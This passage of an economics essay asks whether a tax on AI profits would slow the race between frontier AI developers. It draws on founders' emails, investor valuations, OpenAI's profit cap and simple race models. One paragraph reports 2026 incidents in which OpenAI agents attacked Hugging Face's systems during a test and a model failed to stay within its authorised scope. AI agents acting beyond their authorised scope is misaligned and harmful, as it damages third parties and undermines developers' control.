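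Jensen's summary concludes that changing compute prices alone doesn't look like an especially promising way to improve safety. That conclusion also applies to a tax on winnings, which works largely by changing the effective price of compute.

### Why a well-designed profits tax does little to slow a race

Economists who design profits taxes usually try not to disturb investment. If a project is worth $12bn and costs $10bn, they want the company to go ahead with it whether or not there is a tax. The simplest way is to let companies deduct every cost immediately and to refund losses at the same rate as the tax on profits. In the formula above, this means raising λ to 1.

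A tax on AI profits can slow the race only if developers don't get the full value of their deductions. A 50% tax raises the effective price of compute by 100% if developers can't use their deductions at all, by 50% if they expect to get half the value, and not at all if they get all of it. Any change that reduces the tax's burden on useful investment also reduces its burden on racing, because a company buys the same chips to find new medicines as to overtake a rival.

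Raising the rate doesn't solve the problem, because with full deductions and shared losses, the effective price of compute is the same under a 90% tax as under a 10% tax. A higher rate only gives the state a larger share of both the prize and the costs. In the earlier example, in which two developers each spent $40bn on a $100bn prize, a 50% tax of this kind would collect $50bn from the prize and contribute $40bn to the costs, raising $10bn. A 50% tax on winnings would raise $50bn if the developers spent the same amount.

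Governments are unlikely to make a profits tax fully neutral. A 50% tax that shared losses would have required the government to send OpenAI about $6.8bn for the third quarter of 2026 alone, and few politicians would want to defend that payment. Real profits taxes will therefore probably have some slowing effect on companies that are losing money, but almost none on companies with large profits from other businesses.

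A government could keep the tax neutral towards investment and still encourage care by letting developers deduct compute and salaries but not fines or compensation after an accident. A company facing a 50% tax would then keep half of each dollar it won but pay damages in full. In the model, this shifts compute from performance to safety if developers expect to pay when something goes wrong. A company that goes bankrupt in a disaster can't pay much, and one that believes its systems are safe doesn't expect to pay at all.

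## Power, prestige and belief as reasons to race

A tax that took all of the winner's profit would still leave the winner with power, fame and the satisfaction of having beaten a rival. A profit tax can therefore slow the race only if developers mostly want to win for the money. Their leaders usually say they don't, but they would have reason to say so even if they did, because claiming a higher purpose helps them recruit scientists and reassure regulators.

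Private messages are better evidence. Elon Musk helped found OpenAI as a non-profit in 2015, left its board in 2018 and later sued the company for becoming a for-profit business. The case made many of the founders' emails public, and *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* collects them along with others that OpenAI published itself. The emails aren't neutral either, since both sides had a case to win and the founders were often bargaining when they wrote. The trial didn't settle what had motivated the founders, because the jury found in May 2026 that Musk had sued too late and did not rule on the merits (Goldman, 2026, *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*).

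### Control, and fear of a rival's control

Some people want control over a decisive technology regardless of how much money it makes. The best-documented case is the fight over OpenAI in 2017, when its founders were discussing whether to turn it into a company. Musk wanted 50–60% of the equity, according to a message from Greg Brockman, another founder. Musk wrote that he "would unequivocally have initial control of the company", but that this would change quickly as the board grew.

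Brockman and a fourth founder, Ilya Sutskever, doubted that Musk would give up control. "Absolute control is extremely important to you", they told him in an email quoted in ABC News' *OpenAI's legal battle with Elon Musk reveals internal turmoil*, pointing out that he insisted on being chief executive while saying he hated the job. They were also suspicious of Sam Altman, who now runs OpenAI. They couldn't understand why the chief executive title mattered so much to Altman, and asked him whether AGI was really his main motivation. Musk broke off the talks within minutes.

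Money mattered too, at least to Brockman. "Financially, what will take me to $1B?" he wrote in his notes that month, according to Fortune (2026). He thought that accepting Musk's terms would destroy both "our ability to choose" and "the economics". In 2026 he testified that his stake was worth almost $30bn (Bloomberg Law, *Musk’s Lawyer Pushes OpenAI’s Brockman to Give Back $29 Billion*, 2026). A tax on AI profits would have reduced his concern with profit but not his concern with control.

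A developer may also race to keep a particular rival from winning. In May 2015 Altman wrote to Musk that nobody could stop humanity from developing AI, so it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first". Google had bought DeepMind, the leading laboratory of the time, and Musk wrote in 2016 that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress". He and his co-founders feared that its head, Demis Hassabis, might create an "AGI dictatorship".

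Their conduct fits what they wrote. Musk wanted OpenAI to announce a $1bn funding commitment instead of $100m so that it wouldn't look hopeless beside Google and Facebook, and he promised to cover whatever other donors didn't. When the founders heard that DeepMind was about to make counteroffers to their staff, they raised the founding team's salaries from $175,000 to $275,000. OpenAI was a non-profit, so its donors could expect no return on their money. I think this is the clearest evidence that people will spend money on racing for reasons other than profit.

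### Prestige and mission

Scientific prestige means recognition from other researchers for making a discovery. Liang Wenfeng, founder of the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek, gives this motive unusual weight. In a 2024 interview translated in ChinaTalk's *Deepseek*, he says that engineers feel a great sense of accomplishment when others follow their innovations, and that publishing them "earns us respect". He also says that Chinese AI cannot follow America forever.

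DeepSeek had given away its models, built no consumer products and raised no outside capital. For one model, it charged about a seventieth of the price of OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo, and Liang said this still left a small profit. He has also described his aims in much the same way to different audiences. *The Madness of High-Flyer* (Yu, 2023) reported that the new laboratory wanted to build real human-level AI and not just copy ChatGPT. Leaked minutes of a 2026 meeting with investors, who might have preferred to hear about profits, give a similar impression. ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis* interprets them to mean that Liang considers advanced machine intelligence the only problem worth solving right now.

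Prestige can also be commercially useful, though. Liang says DeepSeek's real protection against competitors is its team, and respect from other engineers helps keep a team together. Similarly, in 2016 Musk wanted OpenAI to produce a significant result within six to nine months so that talented people would take the laboratory seriously.

Belief in a mission differs from power and prestige because a believer should be glad to see anyone complete it. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised that if a careful project that shared its values came close to building AGI first, it would "stop competing with and start assisting this project". The charter suggests doing this once the project has a better-than-even chance of succeeding within two years. A developer that meant this would have a gap of nearly zero in the race formula.

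But OpenAI decides for itself whether a rival shares its values. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, thinks Anthropic is winning the race, yet OpenAI is still competing with it. A mission can also be a reason to hurry. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, believes AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and writes that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. Someone who thinks this way may not care who wins but may still believe that each month of delay means more deaths.

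### Wanting the safer developer to lead

Amodei said at a Council on Foreign Relations event that Anthropic's founders left OpenAI because they thought its leaders weren't taking the risks seriously. He hopes for a "race to the top", in which a careful company pulls its competitors towards better practices. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he says that this works best for the company in the lead, but admits that "being ahead also accelerates the field".

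Amodei gives a plausible example of how Anthropic can influence other companies. When someone takes a job at Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, he asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down, and those companies usually become more interested in the practice. He adds in a footnote that a company that isn't ahead can still have this influence, but less of it. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz takes this as a reason for Anthropic not to race for the lead, since its progress also pushes others to build superintelligence sooner.

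The same conviction has already brought two frontier developers into the race. People who were worried about it founded OpenAI to be a safer alternative to Google, and later Anthropic to be a safer alternative to OpenAI.

A small change to the model of Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman shows how two well-meaning developers could make each other less careful. Suppose that neither of them cares who wins (e = 0), that neither knows any capability, and that μ = 1. In the original model both would take every precaution. Now suppose that each wrongly believes that the other's system would be safe with a probability of only r. A developer that chooses a safety level s = r + δ then expects to win with probability (1 − δ)²/2, and the chance of a safe outcome, as it sees things, is

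r + δ(1 − δ)²/2

This is largest when δ is one third, so the developer chooses to be only a third of a point safer than it believes its rival to be. Any further precautions would make the rival too likely to win. If r is 0.5, both choose a safety level of 0.83, and the real risk of disaster is 17% instead of zero. Taxing the prize would achieve nothing, because neither developer wants it. Each would need a way to check how careful the other is.

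### A prize that the tax can't reach

Control and prestige can go into the formula as an extra prize, V, which the winner keeps in full. The winner then ends up with G + P(1 − t) + V and the loser with G, so the gap is

e = (P(1 − t) + V) / (G + P(1 − t) + V)

The table shows the risk of disaster for two developers when nobody knows any capability, with G = 1, P = 4 and μ = 1.

| Untaxable prize, V | No tax | 50% tax on the money | 100% tax on the money |
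|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 37.5% | 25% | 0% |
| 1 | 40% | 33.3% | 0% |
| 2 | 41.7% | 37.5% | 25% |
| 4 | 43.8% | 41.7% | 37.5% |

In the last row, the winner values power and prestige as much as money. A 50% tax lowers the risk by only about two percentage points. A 100% tax leaves the risk at 37.5%, the same as with no tax and no power or prestige at stake. If all developers know each other's capability, the risk is 63% with no tax, 61% with a 50% tax and 59% with a 100% tax.

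With these settings, a tax can remove the risk only if V, the value the developer places on power and prestige, is no larger than G, the benefit it would get from anyone's safe AI. This condition is hard to meet for someone who hopes to shape the future of humanity, but easier for an ordinary shareholder, who gets no power from the company's victory.

Fear of a rival lowers the loser's payoff in the formula. If a rival's victory harms the loser as much as the shared benefit helps it, the loser's payoff is zero, the same as after a disaster. The gap is then 1 at every tax rate, even 100%. If the harm cancels only half of the shared benefit, and V is zero, a 50% tax lowers the risk from 44% to 40%.

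Nobody has measured V, and what people say about themselves gives little idea of its size. Altman's finances are more informative. In 2022, after more than three years as OpenAI's chief executive, he told Musk that he had no equity in the company and never had. He raced during those years even though he had no equity, and a tax on the company's profits would have cost him nothing directly.

### Ambition still needs capital

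The best reply is that Altman had to raise money from people who wanted a return, so the break-even constraint applied to him too. OpenAI's early history supports this.

OpenAI was a non-profit founded partly out of fear of Google, but it had to offer people profits to stay in the race. By January 2018 its founders could see that donations wouldn't be enough. Brockman reported that rich people had some appetite for donating and a "very large appetite" for investing. Andrej Karpathy, a founding researcher who had moved to Tesla, warned that OpenAI's funding model couldn't reach the scale it needed to compete with Google. Musk wrote at the end of that year that OpenAI needed "billions per year immediately or forget it".

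In 2019 OpenAI set up a company that limited investors' profits. First-round investors could earn up to 100 times their investment, and the non-profit would own anything beyond that. The cap worked like a 100% windfall tax with a very high threshold, and it didn't deter investors. As OpenAI prepared to announce the new structure, Altman was discussing an investment of several billion dollars.

A tougher limit might not have changed much at that stage. An investor who will either multiply her money by 100 or lose it all breaks even if the chance of success is 1%. A 50% tax on her winnings raises that break-even chance to about 2%, and nobody can tell a 1% chance from a 2% chance in a new industry. Some early funders also wanted something other than profit. According to a 2018 message to Musk, several large companies seemed willing to invest "just for access reasons".

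The tax matters more as the price of entry rises. Suppose someone buys shares in a company valued at $1.4trn, like Anthropic in December 2026, and hopes it will be worth $3trn. If the shares otherwise become worthless, she needs a 47% chance of success to break even without the tax and a 93% chance with it. Founders who need many such investors can't ignore the tax, whatever their own motives.

### Founders who can wait

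Some founders don't need outside investors. DeepSeek belonged to High-Flyer, the hedge fund of its founder, Liang Wenfeng, and took no outside money for about three years. Liang said in 2024 that money had "never been the problem" and that American bans on exporting advanced chips were. When DeepSeek finally raised RMB50bn (about $7bn) in May 2026, Liang put in 40%, according to The Low Down. A tax on future profits would hardly have affected DeepSeek's early years, when Liang was in effect funding it himself.

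A rich parent company can wait just as long for profits. Karpathy estimated that DeepMind's operating expenses in 2016, excluding computing power, were about $250m, while Alphabet earned roughly $20bn. Alphabet could have covered those expenses with little more than 1% of its profit, even if DeepMind never earned anything. Mark Zuckerberg controls Meta and has openly accepted the risk of overspending on AI.

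However, waiting for profits costs far more than it used to. DeepSeek's 2026 funding round would cover less than two months of OpenAI's expected cash burn for that year. Even Musk, who had promised to make up any shortfall in OpenAI's first $1bn, wanted Tesla's income to support the project once he thought it needed billions a year. So a profits tax could still restrain ambitious founders at OpenAI and Anthropic, which depend on outside capital. It would do much less to restrain Alphabet, Meta or a laboratory that can stay close to the frontier cheaply. Governments can wait longer for profits than any of these developers, particularly if they fear that another country will win the race.

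### The pauses of 2026

During an internal test in July 2026, a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then paused some of its training for two weeks, according to Axios's *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (August 2026). Anthropic had incidents of its own, and announced in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) that it had paused some higher-risk training for several weeks. In September OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. The model hadn't reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026).

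These decisions cost money, but probably less than they seem to. OpenAI's expected revenue for 2026 averages about $670m a week, but it could keep selling its existing models while it paused training. Shelving a model cost more, because OpenAI had already paid to develop it and gave up any extra sales it would have brought in that autumn.

A company that cared only about profit might have made the same choice. Suppose a new model would bring in an extra $2bn but had a 5% chance of causing an incident that cost the company $50bn in damages and lost business. The expected loss is $2.5bn, so the company would do better to hold the model back. Axios reported in *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic over AI safety* (September 2026) that American regulators were already investigating the industry, which made another incident look more expensive. A founder who wanted power would also have reason to wait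 if a disaster might lead the government to take control of the company.

The pauses show that developers will give up some speed when the consequences of carelessness become serious enough. This is evidence against the idea that they want to win no matter what. But we can't infer from the pauses how much of the reward for winning is money, because the possible consequences of an accident changed while the reward stayed the same.

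Amodei claims that Anthropic has given up revenue or part of its lead "at many points" for its mission. Mowshowitz thinks the company sometimes makes such sacrifices to do the right thing and sometimes doesn't. For example, Anthropic and OpenAI both promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company with the same sort of access as employees, but he says they have given less than that in practice, partly to protect their intellectual property.

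### Asking everyone to slow down

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, agrees with part of the case for a tax. He writes that a race to the bottom "spurred by commercial incentives" can make AI more dangerous, but his remedy leaves those incentives in place. He proposes outside evaluators in every frontier company, then limits on the pace of progress agreed among companies in democratic countries, and finally an attempt to reach agreement with authoritarian governments. He says that coordination would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". His second essay, published that November, adds five principles for legislation, none of them a tax, although he supports higher taxes on AI for other reasons.

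Karpf grants that Amodei's concern is genuine, but points out that Anthropic is ahead and was preparing to sell shares while telling investors about a possible market of $30trn. A leader benefits if everyone slows down together, because it keeps its lead. Some critics go further and suspect Anthropic of wanting rules that would protect it from competitors, a view discussed in The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI’s speed?* Yet the heads of rival developers supported Amodei's essay. Altman agreed on the need for pacing and promised to admit evaluators too, while Musk wrote only "Dario is right", according to Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started*. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reports that Hassabis also expressed support. If the plan mainly protected Anthropic's lead, its competitors would have had good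 reason to oppose it.

The employees' letter *Pacing the Frontier*, published on July 28th 2026, had already made a similar request. According to CNN, its signatories wanted the American government to support an international effort to build tools that could "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They asked for the ability to slow down if necessary, rather than an immediate slowdown. Reece (2026) quotes the letter's reference to "the option to buy time".

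akrolsmir (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier*, copied the list of signatories on the first day and counted 1,134, of whom 267 were anonymous. The named ones included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, as Fortune (2026) reports. OpenAI and Anthropic soon endorsed the letter as companies, according to Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. Meta's leaders were less united. On the day its chief scientist signed, Zuckerberg complained that the discourse of rival laboratories was "overwhelmingly filled with doom", as The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* reports.

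The letter may not show that its signatories put safety above money, even though many of them probably own shares in their employers. In the invented case from the beginning, each of the two developers could expect $6bn more if both agreed to be careful than if both rushed. A 50% tax would make them just as careful, but each could expect $19bn less. Developers that cared only about profit would therefore ask the government to help them coordinate, and would oppose the tax. Developers that wanted power or feared a rival could sign the same letter, as long as they trusted the government to hold everyone else to the agreement.

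## Investors who expect one company to dominate

OpenAI and Anthropic can't pay for their plans out of today's profits, so they sell shares to investors who hope for much larger profits later. A tax on those later profits would affect the companies now, because investors would pay less for the shares. Whether the companies would then build more slowly depends on how much money they need to raise and what investors expect from the shares.

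### The price of a bet on dominance

Suppose investors treat a company's shares as a bet that it will dominate AI, and expect the shares to be worthless if it doesn't. The whole company is then worth roughly

chance of dominance × (1 − t) × prize

with the prize discounted to today's money. If the chance is 10% and the prize is $20trn, the company is worth $2trn without a tax. Both inputs are invented, but the result is realistic. Anthropic was worth about $2trn when its shares began trading in November 2026, according to The Korea Times' *Anthropic tops SpaceX with record $2 trillion Nasdaq debut* (2026).

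The Financial Times has reported that OpenAI expects to spend $856bn on compute through 2030. Anthropic's commitments are similar, at nearly $900bn. If the company in the example has to raise $856bn by selling new shares, it can do so only if the whole company is worth at least that much. The tax therefore stops the funding when

(1 − t) × $2trn < $856bn, or t > 57%

| Tax | Value of the company | Share that new investors get | What existing owners keep |
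|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | $2,000bn | 43% | $1,144bn |
| 25% | $1,500bn | 57% | $644bn |
| 50% | $1,000bn | 86% | $144bn |
| 60% | $800bn | Can't raise the money | – |

A tax below 57% does not change how fast the company builds. At 50%, for example, the company still buys every chip it planned to buy. New investors pay less for each share, so they are no worse off than without the tax, and the existing owners bear the whole cost.

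The founders would hate this, but they might accept it. The Korea Times puts the combined stake of Anthropic's seven founders at about 10%, worth nearly $150bn at the offering price. They also hold a special class of share that lets them largely run the company, according to Mowshowitz, so selling more ordinary shares needn't make them lose control.

But owners who care mainly about money might start building less at a tax rate below 57%. Suppose the last $100bn of compute raises the chance of dominance from 9.4% to 10%. Without a tax, that increase is worth $120bn, so they buy the compute. A tax above 17% makes that last $100bn a bad investment. The whole plan stops being worthwhile at 57%, and that threshold fits owners who mainly want to win better than owners who mainly want profit.

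Anthropic's listing suggests that a successful company could absorb a higher tax on profits and still sell its shares. It sold them at $83, and they closed the first day at $97.17, according to Gulf News' *Anthropic jumps 17% in biggest Wall Street IPO ever*. If investors had been certain of an extra 15% tax on all future profits, the closing price would have been about $83, the price at which Anthropic had already sold all the shares it offered.

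### When a modest tax is enough

The 57% threshold is very sensitive to its inputs. It also assumes that investors pay for all the compute, but customers will pay for much of it. OpenAI forecast a cash shortfall of $278bn from 2026 to 2030, so the last column of the next table uses that figure instead.

| Chance of dominance | Prize | Untaxed value | Tax that stops an $856bn plan | Tax that stops a $278bn plan |
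|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | $20trn | $4trn | 79% | 93% |
| 10% | $20trn | $2trn | 57% | 86% |
| 10% | $10trn | $1trn | 14% | 72% |
| 5% | $8trn | $0.4trn | Fails without a tax | 31% |

Halving the prize cuts the threshold for the larger plan from 57% to 14%. Delay can have the same effect, because a $20trn prize that arrives in five years is worth only about $10trn today to investors who want a return of 15% a year.

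The tax deters investors less if they doubt it will last. Investors who think there is an even chance that a later government will repeal it before the profits arrive will treat a 50% tax as a 25% tax. In the main example, they would fund the company even if the announced rate were 100%.

A modest tax works when investors are already close to pulling out, as some may be. The Korea Times reports that in the weeks before Anthropic's listing, many investors had begun to doubt that the returns would justify the spending and the debt, and OpenAI has struggled to fill its latest funding round. A small tax could now stop a project that a much larger one wouldn't have stopped in a boom, though in a slump the market would be slowing the race anyway.

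### OpenAI's profit cap

The nearest thing to a real test is OpenAI's 2019 cap on its investors' profits, which sent anything above the limit to the non-profit.

OpenAI introduced the cap as part of a new structure meant to help it grow faster than it could as a charity, not to slow itself down. In its announcement, OpenAI (2019) said that it had decided to grow much faster than planned and wanted to raise capital "while still serving our mission". OpenAI also said the cap should encourage people to balance commercial aims with safety instead of only maximising profit, according to Reuters' *Exclusive-OpenAI's stunning $150 billion valuation hinges on upending corporate structure, sources say* (2024).

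Altman was also worried about who would get the money. *Not for Private Gain* (2025), an open letter from former employees and others who opposed OpenAI's later restructuring, quotes him as saying in 2020 that the company might "capture the light cone of all future value in the universe". He thought it would be unacceptable for one group of investors to own that.

The 100-times limit applied only to the first round. Fortune (2019) reported that later backers would have different caps, and OpenAI negotiated these with each investor. The forum post *Info on OpenAI's "profit cap"* collects what is known about them. Altman said in 2021 that the cap was "single digits now", apparently for new investments. Two publications reported in 2023 that the caps would rise by 20% a year from 2025, but OpenAI hadn't confirmed this. A cap growing that fast would barely limit an investor who would be happy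 with a 20% annual return.

Capping investors' returns at a single-digit multiple of what they paid can be harsher than a tax. If a tax makes a bet unattractive, the company can compensate by offering its shares at a lower price. A lower price doesn't help under the cap, because the most an investor can receive falls with the amount she pays. If the cap is eight times the investment and the chance of success is 10%, she can expect at most 80 cents for each dollar, whatever the share price. Such a cap rules out long shots but hardly matters to someone who expects to double her money.

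Investors accepted these terms for several years. OpenAI had received $137m in cash donations as a non-profit, according to OpenAI (2024). In 2019, under the cap, it raised over $100m in the first round and then $1bn from Microsoft. Reuters reports that the total was more than $10bn by September 2024, most of it from Microsoft.

### How investors got rid of it

In the autumn of 2024, OpenAI sought $6.5bn at a valuation of $150bn. Reuters reported that the valuation depended on OpenAI removing its cap on investors' profits, and that if the company failed to do so it would have to renegotiate the valuation, probably downwards. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, also attributed part of the valuation to the promised restructuring (CSET, 2024). That December, OpenAI wrote that investors wanted to back it but, at this scale of investment, needed "conventional equity".

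The Japanese investment company SoftBank made the demand more explicit. In March 2025 it agreed to lead an investment of up to $40bn in OpenAI, in two payments. SoftBank's *Announcement Regarding Follow-on Investments in OpenAI* (2025) says the second payment would be up to $30bn if OpenAI changed its "economic waterfall", the rules that determine who gets paid from its profits, but only $10bn if it didn't. The deadline was the end of 2025, or early 2026 in some circumstances. Reuters' *OpenAI must complete for-profit transition by year-end to raise full $40 billion* (2025) reports that OpenAI previously had two years to make the change.

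Half of the $40bn therefore depended on who would receive profits that OpenAI might not earn for a decade. This is good evidence for the third premise of the case for a tax, that a claim on distant profits can affect a company's budget today.

It isn't clear how much of the $20bn depended on the cap itself, because investors also disliked Microsoft's right to a large share of future profits. Holmes, Drew and Koehn write in *Why Microsoft Will Likely Keep Its Iron Grip on OpenAI’s Future Profits* that this right lowered the value of newer investors' shares, much as a tax would. Microsoft also receives a percentage of OpenAI's revenue until 2030. China Daily (2026) reports that the two companies limited the total in April 2026, which could help OpenAI attract investors before it sells shares to the public. OpenAI still raised tens of billions of dollars while Microsoft held these claims.

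Altman gave a different explanation for removing the cap in a letter published by OpenAI (2025). He wrote that the cap had made sense when "there might be one dominant AGI effort" but not in a world with many good AGI companies. Obsolete's *Four Predictions About OpenAI's Plans To Retain Nonprofit Control* disputes this, arguing that if OpenAI no longer expected to dominate, its investors would never reach the cap and had no reason to object to it. Their objections suggested that they still thought enormous profits were possible.

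I think that inference is too strong for the later investors. SoftBank's deal valued OpenAI at $300bn, including the new money. With a cap of eight times the investment, an investor would reach the limit when the company was worth about $2.4trn, which is less than Apple, Microsoft or Nvidia is worth today. The caps that OpenAI offered in 2025 aren't public, but if they were still in single digits, an investor could object to them without expecting OpenAI to dominate.

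In *Built to benefit everyone*, Taylor (2025) announced on October 28th that the change was complete. Every owner now has ordinary stock. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the non-profit, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, received 26%, worth about $130bn, while Microsoft had roughly 27% and employees and other investors had the remaining 47%. The foundation will also receive more shares if the share price is more than ten times higher after 15 years. This preserves a little of the cap's effect, but only if OpenAI becomes worth something like $5trn. SoftBank paid its last $22.5bn on December 26th, according to its *Completion of Additional $22.5 Billion Investment in OpenAI* (2025).

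### Whether the cap slowed anything

It is hard to find a moment when the cap slowed OpenAI down. The company launched ChatGPT under it and had more than 300m weekly users by the end of 2024. When OpenAI stood to lose $20bn because of the cap, it removed the cap and kept its plans. It might have raised more money and moved even faster without a cap, but there is no way to check this.

The episode is still weak evidence about a tax on every developer. The 100-times limit was so generous that little can be learned from the early years about a strict tax. Judging from the later years could lead to overestimating how much a tax would deter investment, because investors who disliked OpenAI's terms could put their money into Anthropic or xAI, which gave them a lot of bargaining power. If all American developers paid the same tax, investors would have to move their money abroad or out of frontier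 AI to avoid it. They could lobby for repeal, but they couldn't secure it by making their next payment conditional on it, as they did with the cap.

### What investors think they are buying

Some large investors talk as if they are betting on one company to win. SoftBank called OpenAI the partner closest to achieving AGI and said it wanted OpenAI's growth to raise the value of its own holdings.

Anthropic's prospectus also describes a race. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as saying that the company's core plan is recursive self-improvement, in which its AI builds better AI, and that the company will lose to its rivals if it doesn't achieve this. David Hsu, a professor at the Wharton School, told CBS News that Anthropic was asking investors "to fund a race to more autonomous AI" while admitting that capability could outpace safety (*Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*).

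Investors could justify Anthropic's share price by expecting it to be one of several successful companies. At the close of its first day of trading, the company was worth about $1.75trn, according to Gulf News. Investors willing to pay 25 times annual profit would need to expect about $70bn in profit a year, which would take revenue of roughly $233bn at a 30% profit margin. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $17bn, or $68bn at an annual rate, so it would have to grow to about three and a half times that. It grew twelvefold in the previous year.

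Other buyers aren't making that calculation. Lukas Muehlbauer, an analyst at the research firm IPOX, told The Korea Times that some of the demand might come from investors who didn't want to miss a rare opportunity, even with long-term profits in doubt. Some buyers sold on the first day for a quick gain. Nvidia and Google were among the companies that bought shares in a separate $26bn sale. They sell chips or computing power to AI developers, so they have another reason to want Anthropic to grow.

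These groups would respond differently to a tax. A windfall tax on profits above, say, $100bn a year would take a lot from an investor who hopes for dominance but nothing from one who expects annual profits of $70bn, who would go on funding the company at the same price. Someone who plans to sell next month cares about the tax only if the next buyer is worried about it. An ordinary tax on all profits would affect the first two investors about equally, but judging by the models of the race, this kind of tax often does little to make developers more careful.

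Investors have had some warning of a tax. Anthropic's prospectus lists AI-specific taxes among the risks, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* (2026). Senator Sanders had announced his share levy that June, and Senator Elizabeth Warren had proposed a tax on data centres, as Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) reports. The Democrats then won the midterm elections decisively, shortly before the listing. Anthropic still sold its shares above its original range of $70 to $78. Buyers may have expected President Trump to veto any such tax, or they may have been willing to pay the price anyway, but in either case talk of taxes hasn't yet made capital scarce.

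### Haste before the tax starts

A tax that starts several years after its announcement could make developers hurry. Suppose a developer can release a system in 2029 after rushed testing, or in 2030 after careful testing. The early release brings in an extra $20bn of profit but adds a 10% chance of an accident that destroys all the company's profits from 2030 onwards, worth $300bn.

Without a tax, the accident risk costs the developer $30bn on average, more than the extra $20bn it would earn by releasing early, so it waits. If a 50% tax starts in 2030, the later profits are worth only $150bn to the developer and the risk costs $15bn. The extra $20bn is earned in 2029 and isn't taxed, so the delayed start makes it worthwhile for the developer to release the system early. If the tax covers 2029 as well, early release brings in $10bn and costs $15bn, and the developer waits again.

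People rearrange their income around announced taxes. At the end of 2012, many American companies paid special dividends because they expected the tax on dividends to rise in January. In Britain, high earners brought income forward before a 50% top rate began in April 2010. These cases show that the incentive is real, but not that it would change the pace of research, because finishing a frontier model a year early is much harder than changing the date of a payment. I would worry more about developers cutting the last few months of testing, which is closer to changing a payment date.

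Companies that aren't yet profitable have less profit to bring forward before a tax starts. OpenAI expects to burn cash until 2030, so a tax starting in 2029 would give it little reason to rush to earn profits before then. OpenAI might even delay some spending if costs were deductible only after the tax began.

Investors could still press the company to earn revenue sooner. OpenAI says it built its first product because, by 2020, it had to show that its technology could make money before AGI arrived in order to raise more capital. A tax that made distant profits less attractive would give investors another reason to ask for products now. Earlier sales attract competitors, but they can also have some benefit for safety. OpenAI says that releasing the product taught it how much safety in the real world differs from what it expected in the laboratory.

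A company with plenty of money can more easily refuse such requests. On the day of Anthropic's listing, Amodei promised to take as long as necessary to make the company's systems safe and said that its stronger finances had increased its resolve, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. That was a convenient thing to say after raising so much money, but the promise would be harder to keep if a tax left Anthropic short of cash.

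A government could avoid much of the haste by taxing all profits from the day it announces the tax. Some haste would remain, because legislatures debate taxes for months or years before passing them, which gives investors advance warning.

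## Defensive spending by established technology companies

Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta already earn the sort of profits that investors in OpenAI and Anthropic hope for, and AI could take those profits away. If people ask a rival's AI instead of searching on Google, or use AI agents in place of Microsoft's software, the established company loses money it earns today. It may therefore race to protect its existing profits as well as to win new ones from AI, and a tax on AI profits would apply only to the new ones.

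Suppose an established technology company earns a profit of 60 from its existing business. If it wins the race, it keeps that profit and earns another 40 from AI. If it loses, it earns nothing. Its stake in the race, the difference between these two outcomes, is 100. A 50% tax on AI profits would halve the 40 but not affect the 60, so the stake would fall only to 80. Even a 100% tax on AI profits would leave a stake of 60.

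A 50% tax on all the company's profits cuts the stake further, to 50, but may slow the company less because it can deduct its spending. Suppose that spending another 9 would raise its chance of winning by 10 percentage points. Without a tax, that increase is worth 10, so the company spends the money. Under the tax on AI profits, the increase is worth 8, so the company doesn't spend the money if it can't deduct the cost from the taxed profits. Under the tax on all profits, the increase is worth only 5, but the spending costs 4.5 after the deduction, so the company goes ahead.

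The tax on all profits may still make the company more careful. In the race formula, the old profit works like the untaxable power and prestige discussed earlier. Suppose two developers have the same proportions at stake (a new prize of 4 and an old business of 6), with an untaxed shared benefit of 1, μ = 1 and no information about capabilities. The risk of disaster falls modestly, from 45% without a tax to 44% with a 50% tax on AI profits and 40% with a 50% tax on all profits.

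### When an established company outspends a newcomer

Economists have argued for decades about whether a dominant company has more reason than a newcomer to innovate. In 1982 Richard Gilbert and David Newbery argued that a monopolist will often outspend newcomers to keep its position. According to *Comment on Gilbert and Newbery's "Preemptive patenting and the persistence of monopoly"*, their thesis applies even to a monopolist that is worse at research than its rivals.

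This is because competition reduces profit. A newcomer with the better technology would have to cut prices to win customers, so it might earn only 70 where the established company would have earned 100. If the two were bidding for a patent on that technology, the newcomer would pay up to 70 and the established company up to 100.

Arrow's *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* (1962) had made the opposite point. A monopolist that nobody threatens keeps its profit of 60 without innovating. The new technology would raise that profit to 100, a gain of 40, while the newcomer starts from nothing and gains 70. Economists call this the replacement effect, because the monopolist would partly be replacing its own business.

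The two arguments differ over what happens if the established company does nothing. Let q be the probability that a rival then takes its old business. Its stake is

40 × (1 − t) + 60 × q

where t is the tax on AI profits. Arrow's case is q = 0 and Gilbert and Newbery's is q = 1.

| Company | Stake without a tax | Stake with a 50% tax on AI profits | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Established, secure (q = 0) | 40 | 20 | 50% |
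| Established, even chance of displacement (q = 0.5) | 70 | 50 | 29% |
| Established, certain to be displaced (q = 1) | 100 | 80 | 20% |
| Newcomer | 70 | 35 | 50% |

The tax has the least effect on the companies that feel most threatened, which also have the most reason to hurry. It also favours established companies over newcomers. Without a tax, an established company has more at stake than a newcomer if it thinks its chance of being displaced is above 50%. The tax lowers this threshold to 25%.

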